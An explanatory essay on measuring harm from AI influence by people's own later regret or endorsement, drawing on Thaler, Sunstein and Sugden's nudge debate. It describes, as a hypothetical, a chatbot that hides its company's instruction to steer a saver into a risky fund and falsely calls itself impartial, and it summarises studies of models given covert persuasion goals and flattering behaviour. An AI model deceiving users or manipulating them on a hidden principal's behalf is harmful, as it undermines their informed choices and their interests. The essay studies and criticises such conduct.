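# The "as judged by themselves" standard: regret and endorsement as measures of harm from AI influence

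## What does it mean to measure harm by the influenced person's own verdict?

Under the "as judged by themselves" standard, a person's own judgement determines whether an influence on their choice was good or bad for them, not the judgement of the influencer or an outside observer. The phrase comes from *Nudge*, a 2008 book in which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued for arranging people's options in ways that leave them better off in their own judgement.

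Researchers have since applied the idea to artificial intelligence. People now ask chatbots about money, health and relationships, and the company behind a chatbot may have its own interest in the answer. In a typical experiment, a chatbot pushes people towards some choice or belief, the researchers then reveal what it was doing, and the participants report whether they stand by the result.

### One case and three standards

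Ana, a hypothetical saver, is choosing between two funds for her pension contributions: a safe one that grows slowly, and a risky one that may grow much faster or lose a large part of its value. She leans towards the safe fund because she wants savings she never has to think about, and she asks a chatbot for help. The chatbot's company earns more when customers pick the risky fund, so it has instructed the chatbot to favour that fund and keep the instruction secret. The chatbot calls its advice impartial, describes the risky fund's good decades at length and says little about its bad years. Ana chooses the risky fund. Afterwards, a researcher tells her about the instruction. What would show that the chatbot had harmed her?

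The case is plausible. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) told participants they were testing an investment platform and had them divide a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a high-risk one. Some participants then talked to a language model with a covert goal of moving them towards one of the funds, while others read a set of one-sided information cards. Everyone divided the money again and decided whether to stake a small bonus on the result. The session ended with a debriefing, in which researchers tell participants what they hid from them and why.

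Ana's chatbot was steering her. Steering is influence by an AI system towards a result that someone other than the user has set, or that the system's training rewards. It overlaps with nudging, which means changing how options are presented in a way that predictably alters choices without removing any option or much changing its cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives the examples of a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level and an employer who enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Ana could still have chosen the safe fund at the same price, so the chatbot's slanted presentation technically fits that definition. But Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to serve the chooser's good as she sees it, while the chatbot's presentation was meant to increase the company's revenue.

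One way to judge whether the chatbot harmed Ana is to look at her money. If the risky fund falls by a third and the safe one would have held its value, she is poorer because of the chatbot, whatever she thinks about it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) quotes a similar definition, that an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. An observer can apply this standard even if Ana knows or remembers nothing.

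Its weakness is that it depends on luck. If the fund had doubled, the same chatbot following the same instruction would have left her better off. An observer can avoid this by judging the gamble as it stood when she took it. But then the observer has to decide how much risk was too much for Ana, who may or may not care more about peace of mind than about her balance at retirement. Akbulut and colleagues had a similar problem, because they had invented both funds and nobody could say which one a participant ought to have preferred. They recorded changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harm, and noted that such a change is harmful only if it goes against the person's self-interest.

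Under a process standard, harm depends on how the chatbot got its way, regardless of the money. The chatbot hid its goal and called itself impartial, which is enough to count as harm. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation, which they define as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, as a harm in itself, even when it fails. Researchers can also look for manipulation in transcripts. In the study's conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, when the prompt told the model to use them. When the prompt gave the model only the covert goal, 8.8% did. A developer can count these cues before anyone outside the company has used the model.

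However, the counts are a poor guide to what happened to any particular person. The same study found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) collected 1,035 advice conversations, most of them with a chatbot pursuing a hidden incentive, and scored the transcripts with existing automated tests for manipulation and persuasion. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak, at about 0.14. In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that manipulative language is a property of a text, and that its effect can only be found by measuring the person.

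Researchers must also decide what to count as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most theories by whether they define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It finds no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

The remaining option is to tell Ana what happened and ask her. She may express endorsement, which means approving afterwards of the influence or of the choice or belief it affected. Or she may express regret, which means judging afterwards that she should have chosen or believed otherwise.

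Researchers are drawn to this standard largely because it spares them from deciding what is good for Ana. Deciding for her looks uncomfortably like paternalism, which means replacing a person's judgement about her own good with someone else's, for her benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses a paternalistic act as one that interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because the person interfering believes it will do her good. The company behind Ana's chatbot was not acting paternalistically, since it wanted the fee. It would be if a panel of experts declared the risky fund bad for her over her protests, and the company then retrained the chatbot to push people like her, just as quietly, towards the safe one.

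*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, holds that values are personal and that each person has to discover them for herself. On this view, an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering her, even if the substitution is well meant. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, describes a related ideal, that people should reach conclusions they "would authentically endorse as their own". It warns that an AI system that tries to predict what its users would want on reflection may predict badly, and that acting on a bad prediction could undermine the autonomy it was meant to protect. Asking the person at least replaces the prediction with her own answer. It also works for questions where no observer knows the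 right answer, such as whether to leave a partner.

### Four choices inside "her own verdict"

Ana's own verdict depends on four choices the researcher has to make first, each of which can reverse the result: which version of Ana judges, what she should know beforehand, what exactly she is judging, and whether she answers in words or through her actions.

A person's verdict can depend on when she is asked. Before the conversation, Ana wanted savings she never had to think about, and by that standard the risky fund is a mistake. If the conversation changed her mind, so that she now thinks her old attitude was timid and wants growth, the fund is a success by her new standard. Her earlier and later selves would disagree about the fund, and the chatbot helped shape the later self. Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, concedes that the criterion contains some ambiguity,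 and distinguishes the cases in which people would be content with the result of either of two nudges. Most experiments ask the later self because she is the one still available to answer.

What she learns first matters as much. If the researcher says only that the company had a financial interest, Ana may not mind, since many advisers have one. If the researcher adds that the chatbot deliberately left out the bad years, she may want her money out. Hearing that many independent advisers also recommend riskier funds to people decades from retirement might then reassure her. All three statements could be true, and a debriefing could stop after any of them.

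*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found that people's average ratings of a chatbot's advice after a debriefing depended on what they had known before it. In the experiment, 488 people took advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. About half of them saw notices during the conversation that named the chatbot's manipulative tactics and the incentives behind them. Afterwards everyone received a partial debriefing, which revealed the hidden incentive, and rated the advice a second time. Ratings fell in both groups. On three of the five questions they fell further among people who had seen no notices and were only now learning of the incentive, but the people who had seen notices still gave the advice lower ratings. Part of that gap may reflect the chatbot's influence and not when people learned of the incentive, because the notices had also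 made the chatbot much less persuasive. Beliefs moved 3.3 points towards its objective on a 100-point scale with the notices, and 15.3 points without them.

The verdict also depends on what the person is asked to judge. Ana could judge her choice of the risky fund, her belief that bad years hardly matter over a long period, or the slanted advice that influenced her. She might drop the belief once she has seen the figures, keep the fund for some other reason, and think the advice disgraceful. A researcher would then report endorsement if they asked only about the fund, but rejection if they asked only about the advice.

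People can think less of an influence and still keep the attitudes it left them with. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some of them saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was, but it did not reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. The banner was there from the start, so the experiment did not test what people would say if they learned of the flattery later.

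Finally, Ana can answer in words or by acting. Researchers can collect answers in words with a questionnaire; *Would I regret being different?* (2025), for example, used a five-item Decision Regret Scale. They can also use a post-debrief choice, offering the same decision again after the debriefing to see who changes it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) did this with e-books in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Participants picked a book, in some conditions with a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles, and could then keep it or take one dollar instead. Roughly a third kept the book. After the researchers revealed the promotion and offered the choice again, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points in the conditions with active persuasion, so most of those who had kept their book still kept it.

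Measured by action, that is mostly endorsement, but people could prefer a book to a dollar without approving of the chatbot. Ana could likewise tell the researcher that she wishes she had never opened the chat, yet leave her pension where it is because moving it means a fee and an afternoon of forms. Or she could say she is happy, to avoid looking foolish, and switch funds the next morning.

### A bad outcome and a wrong

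People can judge their own choice separately from the conduct of whoever influenced it, so regret and a sense of being wronged need not go together. If the risky fund does well, Ana might be willing to choose it again but still resent the chatbot for posing as impartial while it worked for someone else. If the fund collapses, she might bitterly regret her choice but hold no grudge against the chatbot, because she expects companies to sell things and thinks she should have checked.

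Bad outcomes and unfair influence can also occur separately outside Ana's case. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) describes an AI system that persuades someone, by honest argument, to eat more healthily, after which the person develops an eating disorder. The outcome is terrible even though the persuasion was fair. Conversely, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* discusses organ donor registers that enrol people unless they opt out. Switching to this default greatly increases registrations, partly through inertia, and one can call the result beneficial while objecting that it bypasses people's deliberation. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) likewise holds that a desirable goal does not remove the ethical problem if AI influence bypasses reasoning or consent.

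Not everyone would separate the loss from the wrong so cleanly. If making one's own decisions is part of a good life, then an influence that takes the decision away makes the person worse off in one respect, however well the fund performs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the view that infringing people's autonomy cannot make them better off to the view that a machine supplying wonderful but unreal experiences cannot. On such a view, Ana's resentment is evidence of both a loss and a wrong. Someone who thinks Ana's well-being consists of money and peace of mind will want to record the two separately.

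Measuring harm by Ana's own verdict differs from applying the process standard, even when she complains that the chatbot wronged her. A researcher applying the process standard counts the chatbot's deception against it whether or not Ana minds. Her own verdict counts the deception only if she objects to it, and she may forgive it or never learn of it.

People's words do not always distinguish regret from resentment. Sharma and colleagues looked for remarks in conversations that would show a user had acted against her own values, and gave "I can't believe I listened to what you said" as an example of regret and "I resent that I didn't listen to my gut" as an example of resentment. But the speaker in the second example resents her own failure to trust herself, and neither remark accuses the AI of anything. They also caution that a conversation without such remarks may still have done harm,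 since people who regret acting on advice often have no reason to return and tell the chatbot.

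## What did Thaler and Sunstein mean by "better off, as judged by themselves"?

The phrase comes from a definition in Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008), which calls a policy "paternalistic" if it tries to influence people's choices in order to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". This definition is broader than the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's because an attempt to influence is enough, even if it doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty. It also leaves choosers to decide what counts as better.

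Thaler and Sunstein open with the example of a school cafeteria. Carolyn, an imaginary director of food services, discovers that she can raise or lower the consumption of many foods by as much as 25% by moving them around. She is therefore a choice architect, someone who organises the setting in which other people choose. Her friends suggest five ways to use this power: arrange the food to make the students best off, arrange it at random, copy what the children would pick on their own, favour the suppliers who pay the largest bribes, or maximise profit. Carolyn can't copy what the children would pick on their own, though that sounds the most respectful option, because what they pick depends on where the food sits. A random arrangement would influence them too, and would leave students at some schools with worse diets than students at others.

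Carolyn therefore influences the children whatever she does, and she needs a rule about what she may aim for. Under the standard, she may nudge choosers towards their own good as they see it. She may not do it for the bribes, or to promote a private theory of how people ought to live. (Children are an awkward first example, since plenty of them would deny that carrots had made them better off.)

Some readers, among them the economist Robert Sugden, took the phrase as a defence against the charge of paternalism. In his 2017 paper on the criterion, Sunstein replies that he and Thaler embrace a mild form of paternalism, and that the phrase is meant to "discipline the content of paternalistic interventions". Sunstein (2016), in *As Judged by Themselves*, had already proposed it as an ordinary test for government power in general, including mandates such as food safety rules, when only the choosers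 are at risk. Nudges that protect other people from harms such as pollution need a different justification.

### The choice people would make at their best

Right after the definition, Thaler and Sunstein add that people often make "pretty bad decisions", meaning worse than those they would have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. No human being meets all four conditions. Thaler and Sunstein use the name "Econ" for the imaginary creature in economics textbooks who does.

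The comparison adds a second judge to the standard. Besides the person as she is, there is an improved version of her who never gets tired, confused or tempted, and whatever that version would choose is the person's latent preference. Thaler appeals to this second judge in Chicago Booth's adaptation of his 2017 Nobel lecture, where he explains "better off as defined by themselves" as the choice people would make with full information and in a "cold state", free of arousal and temptation. He admits that it can be difficult to decide which choices fit this description. Sunstein's 2017 paper lists the conflict between the two judges among the reasonable questions about the criterion.

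The two could disagree about Ana, the saver whose chatbot secretly favoured the risky pension fund. A researcher who reveals the secret instruction and asks for her verdict has improved her information, but hasn't made her better at compound interest or less excited by the prospect of growth. If she keeps the risky fund, she has endorsed it by her own judgement. Someone interested in her latent preference could still insist that a perfectly rational Ana would have moved her money, and no answer from the real Ana could prove them wrong.

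### The planner and the doer

Self-control is the condition that Thaler had studied longest, and his favourite illustration is a dinner party. He put out a large bowl of cashews for his guests, fellow young economists, and saw that they were going to finish it and ruin their appetites, so he took the bowl to the kitchen. The guests thanked him, then began to wonder why they were pleased. In standard economics, an extra option never makes anyone worse off, because they can always turn it down.

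In Thaler and Sunstein's account, the guests' first choice at 7:15 was to eat a few more nuts, their second was to stop, and their last was to empty the bowl. But if the nuts had stayed on the table, the guests would have emptied the bowl by 7:30. Economists call it dynamic inconsistency when people prefer A to B but later choose B over A. Thaler and Sunstein explain it by the difference between cold and hot states. Someone is in a cold state when she thinks calmly on a Tuesday about Saturday's dinner, and in a hot state when she is hungry and can smell the food. Thaler and Sunstein call something tempting if people consume more of it when hot than when cold.

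Thaler and the economist Hersh Shefrin turned the idea into a model, which Thaler summarises in the lecture that Chicago Booth published. The model treats a person as a small organisation made up of a doer, who cares only about pleasure now, and a planner, who wants the doer to have the most pleasure in total over time. At 7:30 the doer enjoys another handful of nuts, but at 8:00 the doer has no appetite for a good dinner. The planner counts both moments and would prefer to stop eating the nuts.

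The planner manages the doer roughly as a boss manages an employee. She can either commit in advance, for example by putting out only as many nuts as the guests should eat, or make the doer feel guilty, which is more flexible but spoils some of the pleasure of every bite. People also get help from others. One of Thaler's colleagues, who kept putting off his doctoral thesis, gave Thaler a series of $100 cheques, one for each of the next few months. If a month passed without a new chapter, Thaler would cash a cheque and spend the money on a party to which the colleague was not invited. The colleague finished in four months without missing a deadline.

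The model gives the standard a reasonably clear meaning in cases like these. Someone who hands over cheques to make procrastination painful has already shown which of her two sides she agrees with, and an outsider who helps that side isn't imposing his own values. But Thaler and Sunstein don't think the planner is always right. They write that a hot state can help people overcome a fear of trying something new, and that sometimes it is best to eat the dessert or fall in love. A choice architect therefore needs some sign of which side a person backs on a particular occasion, such as the guests' thanks at the dinner party.

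### Clear preferences and weak wills

Nine years after *Nudge*, Sunstein divided the cases into three groups. In the first, people have a clear preference beforehand and the nudge helps them act on it. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication, but he is forgetful, so his doctor sends him text messages. Edna, a professor, thinks joining her university's retirement plan is a terrific idea but has never got around to it. The university then starts enrolling everyone automatically, with the right to opt out, and she stays in. Both wanted the result before the nudge and are very glad of it afterwards, so a researcher could ask them at either time and get the same answer.

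Sunstein compares such nudges to a GPS device. The driver sets the destination, and the device picks a route that is presumably better than the one she would have chosen. He calls this means paternalism because it corrects how people pursue their goals without changing the goals. Thaler uses the same comparison and adds that the driver is free to ignore the route. If a chatbot had pointed Ana to the safe fund because she wanted savings she never had to think about, it would have been paternalistic only about means, but the chatbot she actually used worked towards a goal that its company had set.

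People in the second group know they have a self-control problem. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started and has been unable to quit. He stops after the government puts graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets, because he can't bear to look at them. Joan, a student, worries that drinking is harming her work and health. She cuts back after her university announces, accurately, that four out of five students drink no more than twice a month. Sunstein treats these as a special case of the first group, because the planner in each of them wanted the change all along. He and Sugden disagree about how common such people are.

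Sunstein invented all four people and described them as glad of the nudge. Real populations are more mixed, as he acknowledges in *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024). He reviews research by the economist Linda Thunström on calorie labels, which seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people with them. Hunt Allcott and colleagues found a similar pattern for graphic warnings on sugary drinks, and the average person in their large sample was willing to pay about $1 to avoid seeing the warnings. A picture that helps Ted may upset many people who had nothing to give up. An average change in behaviour, even a healthy one, is therefore weak evidence of how many people a nudge has made better off in their own judgement.

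### Evidence of welfare

In the 2017 paper, Sunstein first calls people's own judgements the "lodestar", then corrects himself in the next sentence. He writes that the lodestar is welfare, and that people's judgements are "a good (if imperfect) way to test" whether a nudge has increased it.

The correction changes how a researcher should read a verdict like Ana's. If her judgement settles the matter, regret after a debriefing means the chatbot harmed her and endorsement means it did not. If her judgement is only evidence, either answer could be mistaken, and the researcher should weigh it against other evidence, such as what happened to her savings. Sunstein takes the second view, though he still gives people's judgements a lot of weight. In the 2016 chapter he writes that if people believe a nudge has made them worse off, there is an excellent chance that it has.

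In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) accepts much of John Stuart Mill's argument that ordinary people know far more about their own lives than any official could. But he also argues that choosing involves predicting how we will feel later. Sarah Masters, another of his invented characters, buys a car and turns down a $75 safety package that includes a rear-view camera. She knows how she feels about cameras and about $75, but she may not know how she will feel after a year of reversing with or without a camera.

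Sunstein concludes that regulators should presume in favour of people's choices about their own lives, provided that the choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias. They may set the presumption aside if a choice would make someone's life go badly enough, for example through an early death with too little gained in return. Here he goes beyond the GPS device, because the regulator would be overriding the person's goal and not just helping them reach it. He urges great caution about this, since reasonable people care about different things, but he does not rule it out.

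### When the nudge makes the preference

The third group in the 2017 paper contains people who had no firm preference beforehand, or whose preference the nudge has changed. One example is George, who cares about both the environment and money. He is quite content with cheap electricity from coal. His government then switches everyone to wind power at a slightly higher price unless they opt out. George doesn't bother, and he says he approves of both the policy and his own enrolment. He may have wanted green energy all along, or he may simply like whatever he has, in which case he would have been equally happy with coal.

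Sunstein concedes that the standard does not identify a single best nudge in such cases, because people would approve of the result of more than one. He maintains that it still rules some nudges out. Gretchen enjoys high-calorie lunches until her employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria, after which she chooses salad and enjoys that. The employer may choose either arrangement, because Gretchen would approve of both, but moving the salads would have failed the test if she had disliked the salad.

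That is a weak constraint on anyone who is good at changing what people like. Sunstein recognizes this danger and cites the last lines of George Orwell's *1984*, in which the broken hero loves Big Brother. He proposes two ways to choose among the options that remain.

One is to examine people's welfare directly, which economists sometimes do by finding out what a nudge is worth to the people who receive it. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein describes a study by Allcott and Judd Kessler of home energy reports, which inform households about their energy use. On average, people would pay to get the reports, but some would pay not to get them. Sending them only to people who want them and would benefit could therefore do more good than sending them to everyone. This method still relies on people's own judgement, but it also measures how strongly they hold it.

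The other way is to look at what informed, active choosers typically select. In George's case, a researcher could find households that understood both tariffs and had to choose one, with no default. If most of them picked wind, that would be a reason to make wind the default for people like George. In a 2020 article, Sunstein discusses a related proposal by the legal scholar Jacob Goldin, who separates people whose choice changes with the default from people who choose the same thing under any default. Sunstein finds the distinction helpful but warns that people in the consistent group may be consistently mistaken, for example by giving too little weight to the future.

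### Choice engines

If a nudge helps some people and bothers others, an obvious remedy is to give different people different nudges, which Sunstein thinks AI could do. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, Sunstein (2024) argues that AI-powered "Choice Engines" might save people money and time and protect their health by correcting for missing information and for biases that harm their future selves. Because people care about different things, he wants these engines to be highly personalised and to leave people a lot of freedom to choose.

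The longer *Brave New World?* explains how such an engine would work. The chooser gives some information about herself and her preferences, and receives one or more recommendations. A laptop buyer might ask for a machine that costs less than $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for at least eight hours. Sunstein tried the idea by telling ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and asking which breed to get. He called the answer excellent because it almost perfectly matched his tastes. He was applying his own standard, and he could do so with some confidence because he knows a lot about dogs, as he mentions.

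Pensions are harder, since many people don't know enough to check the advice. Sunstein suggests automatically enrolling employees in the plan most likely to improve their well-being, given what the employer knows about them, and letting them opt out. He notes that they might not have picked this plan themselves, because people sometimes choose without appreciating the risks. A moderately paternalistic engine might put obstacles in the way of a high-fee plan, such as requiring extra clicks or asking whether the employee is sure. A highly paternalistic one would allow only the plan it rated best for her.

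A person uses her own judgement in this process when she describes what she wants and, unless the engine is highly paternalistic, when she decides whether to accept its recommendation. In between, the engine may classify her preference as a mistake. Sunstein imagines a buyer who prefers the cheaper of two cars, although the other costs only $800 more and would save her $8,000 in fuel over ten years. An engine could rank her options as good, better and best, explain the ranking and still show her the rest. His definition of a choice engine does not include asking her a year later whether she is glad she followed the recommendation. The standard in *Nudge* seems to call for that question, especially when the engine recommended something other than what she first said she wanted.

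Sunstein also describes choice engines that would fail the standard outright. He calls some of them "fiendish" because they serve the provider of a pension plan and not the workers, a description that fits Ana's chatbot. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) returns to choice engines and defends freedom of choice on grounds of autonomy and dignity as well as welfare.

### Manipulation

Autonomy and dignity have a larger role in Sunstein's work on manipulation. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015), an early draft on the subject, calls an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. His 2025 book, *Manipulation*, treats whether an act is manipulative and whether it is wrong as separate questions. He argues that a manipulative act can be good, as when someone manipulates a spouse into avoiding a serious health risk.

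In *Evaluating Manipulation*, a chapter of the book, Sunstein (2025) gives two reasons why manipulation is usually wrong, and a person's own judgement plays a different role in each. The welfarist reason is that manipulation replaces the choice of someone who probably knows a lot about her own life with the choice of an outsider who probably doesn't. Her judgement matters here as a source of information, so her later verdict can help show whether ignoring it harmed her. If Ana learns everything and still says that the risky fund suits her, this objection is much weaker in her case. The second reason, which Sunstein calls Kantian, is that manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The chatbot did that to Ana when it hid its instructions, and her later satisfaction with the fund would not undo it.

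Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2*, holds that a well-meant but manipulative nudge is open to ethical objection, certainly if people have not consented to it. Consent might answer that objection, but it has to come before the influence. An experiment that collects only endorsement afterward cannot show that people would have agreed to the influence in advance.

One of the opening cases in *Manipulation* is a social media platform whose AI learns which videos each user is most likely to click on. The platform wants to maximise engagement, and some users, including many teenagers, seem to become addicted. In the terms of *Nudge*, the AI is learning from the doers. The clicks don't show what the planners think of an evening spent on the feed, so someone would have to ask them. An economist who equated choices with preferences would instead have to conclude that the users are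 getting what they want, because every click is a free choice.

Sunstein recommends that the law start with the most egregious practices, some of which he regards as a form of theft. A chapter of *Manipulation* (2025) on a legal right against manipulation gives examples, including automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. Edna also got her pension through automatic enrolment, but she had wanted one for years, whereas few people have ever wanted a subscription they didn't know they were paying for.

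## Why does Sugden say the standard settles less than it seems to?

Sunstein wrote his 2017 paper in answer to Sugden, who thinks that "as judged by themselves" has two meanings and that *Nudge* owes much of its appeal to the confusion between them. The judge can be an imaginary version of the person who never makes mistakes, or the real person, who disapproves of what she is doing even as she does it. The imaginary person could approve of almost any nudge, but the choice architect has to guess her opinions. Real people can give their own opinions, but in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, Sugden (2016) argues that far fewer of them disapprove of their own choices in this way than Thaler and Sunstein's argument needs.

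Sugden examines only the claim that people want to make the choices they are nudged towards, not whether governments should push people towards healthier lives or whether the pushing works. Thaler defended that claim in *Misbehaving* (2015), where he complained that critics seemed incapable of getting the point and wrote that he and Sunstein "just want to reduce what people would themselves call errors".

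### The imaginary judge

To Sugden, the phrase "as judged by themselves" seems to mean that people in similar circumstances can disagree about what is good for them without any of them being wrong, and that a policy maker should respect each person's view. But she can't simply infer those views from people's choices, because nudges work only on choices that depend on how the options are presented. Thaler and Sunstein therefore turn to latent preferences, the choices people would make at their best. To identify those, the policy maker first has to decide which of a person's actual choices were errors.

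Sugden argues that in *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein make that decision by looking at the results. They cite American obesity rates and the link between obesity and early death, and conclude that Americans can't all be choosing the right diet. They infer a mistake in people's reasoning from the obviously bad outcome, without identifying the mistake. Sugden calls this "straightforwardly paternalistic". It could still be good policy, but it rests on Thaler and Sunstein's judgement. He makes an exception for their remark that many overeaters pay other people to help them, which is evidence about the overeaters who pay.

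One of their examples is a person, whom Sugden names Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years and gets no warning until he has a heart attack. Bill has always thought that he eats sensibly. An expert could fairly reply that Bill ignored plenty of evidence to the contrary, but that is the expert's opinion of Bill's reasoning. Before the heart attack, Bill would not have called his diet an error, so nobody can claim that he wanted a nudge. He may well wish afterwards that someone had nudged him, but for Sugden this doesn't show what Bill judged at the time. The same would be true of Ana if she came to regret her pension fund after hearing about the chatbot's secret instruction.

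### The inner rational agent

Sugden developed the criticism of latent preferences with two fellow economists. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that economists who rely on latent preferences picture a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The agent knows what it wants, but the shell misinforms it, distracts it and acts on impulses such as taking the cake. These economists don't believe this literally, but they reason as if it were true when they treat the agent's wishes as the person's own and the rest of her mind as interference.

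They first object that this picture includes no independent test for errors. They describe an experiment in which one group of students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while another group received the mug and then stated the prices at which they would sell it. Both groups could go home with the mug or the money, so they faced the same decision. Yet the median value was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. People pay more attention to losses than to gains, and psychologists can use this to explain both figures without calling either a mistake.

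When several companies sell identical electricity, Infante and colleagues are willing to say that a household makes a mistake if it picks a needlessly expensive tariff, because they can rank the tariffs by price without consulting the household. They don't think mugs or cakes can be ranked this way.

Infante and colleagues also object that a person could be free of every error and still choose differently when the display changes. Joe, an ordinary customer in Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria, takes the cake or the fruit, whichever is at the front. SuperReasoner is like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory containing everything ever published. He knows precisely how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. If there were a formula for turning these two facts into one answer, he could apply it, but Infante and colleagues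 know of no argument that such a formula exists. If neither food is better for him overall, he breaks no rule of reasoning by giving in to the pull he shares with Joe towards whichever is in front.

The cafeteria director wanted to know Joe's latent preference so she could decide where to put the cake. If even SuperReasoner, Joe's perfect counterpart, takes whatever is in front, she still doesn't know where to put it. Requiring a truly rational agent to have a fixed ranking of cake and fruit wouldn't help, because SuperReasoner would then have to make one up, and the director would have no way of discovering it and little reason to impose it on Joe.

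A person can also try to correct his own preferences by thinking harder, as the statistician Leonard Savage did with four gambles. They can be set out as prizes in a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
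| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Savage first saw the gambles described by their probabilities, without the tickets. Like many people, he preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. This embarrassed him, because it contradicted his own theory of rational choice. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under Gambles 1 and 2, and the same under Gambles 3 and 4, so they give no reason to choose one gamble over the other. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. The theory therefore allows someone to pick Gambles 1 and 3, or Gambles 2 and 4, but not 1 and 4 as Savage had. To decide between the two allowed pairs, he asked himself whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he wouldn't, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and felt that he had corrected an error.

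Infante and colleagues disagree. In their view, Savage had described the problem in one more way, felt another inclination, and decided to trust it above the others. He ended up with a pair of preferences he could accept, but a different series of reflections might have led him to the opposite pair.

Philosophers still disagree about how serious the criticism is. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) answers it and defends the view that people are well off when they get what they would want if they were informed.

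### Jane and the cream cake

Sugden accepts the standard when the judge is a real person struggling with self-control. Thaler's dinner guests thanked him for removing the cashews, so it is reasonable to think they had wanted to stop eating them. The same goes for a dieter who accepts dessert while admitting to himself that he shouldn't. Sugden doubts that most people who ignore health advice are like this, and he explains why with a thought experiment about a questionnaire.

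Sugden imagines Jane, who is healthy but seriously overweight. She knows what dieticians recommend but usually chooses the cafeteria's cream cake over its fruit. He imagines asking her which of eight statements best explains this. In one, she says that she always resolves not to have the cake and then can't resist it. The other seven give different sorts of reason. She might say that she enjoys rich food and has no great wish to live to an old age, that she will eat better when she is older, or that most people she knows eat just as much sugar and fat. She might say that her diet probably makes no difference, either because her grandparents were thin and died young or because they were fat and lived long. Or she might say that the experts will have changed their minds in a few years, or that she puts on weight whatever she eats.

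A psychologist could find a familiar bias behind each of these, such as procrastination, conformity or giving too much weight to one's own family. But Jane admits only in the statement about temptation that she failed to do what she herself thought best. In the others, she maintains that she knows what she is doing and that the general advice doesn't fit her. Sugden guesses that most people would pick one of those others, because they prefer not to explain their behaviour as a mistake.

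He then rewrites the statement about temptation to remove the admission. In the new version, Jane has resolved not to eat cake very often, but she has it when she is in the mood, because she doesn't believe in being obsessive about resolutions. An observer might call this a rationalisation, but Jane gives her answer calmly, with no cake in sight, and she approves of breaking her own rule. Sugden concludes that nobody can say her cake-eating goes against her judgement.

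Nobody has filled in this questionnaire, so it is not evidence of how common Jane's attitude is. It does show that the same behaviour could count as regretted or endorsed depending on whether the survey's wording offers Jane a description of it that she can accept without embarrassment.

### Mary's health plan and Thomas's operation

Two of Sunstein's examples of people with no firm preference became important to the argument. In one world, Mary's health insurer enrols her in a Bronze plan, which is cheap but covers less of her medical costs. She prefers it and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world, she starts with the expensive, comprehensive Gold plan and prefers that. Thomas is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. He agrees to it if his doctor recommends it and emphasises what he could lose by refusing, but declines if his doctor advises against it and emphasises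 what he could lose by going ahead.

According to Sunstein, these people are like George in the electricity example. They will be content either way, so their approval cannot show which plan or which advice was better. But he maintains that whether they approve of the result afterwards is "a highly relevant question" for anyone who cares about how people's lives seem to them.

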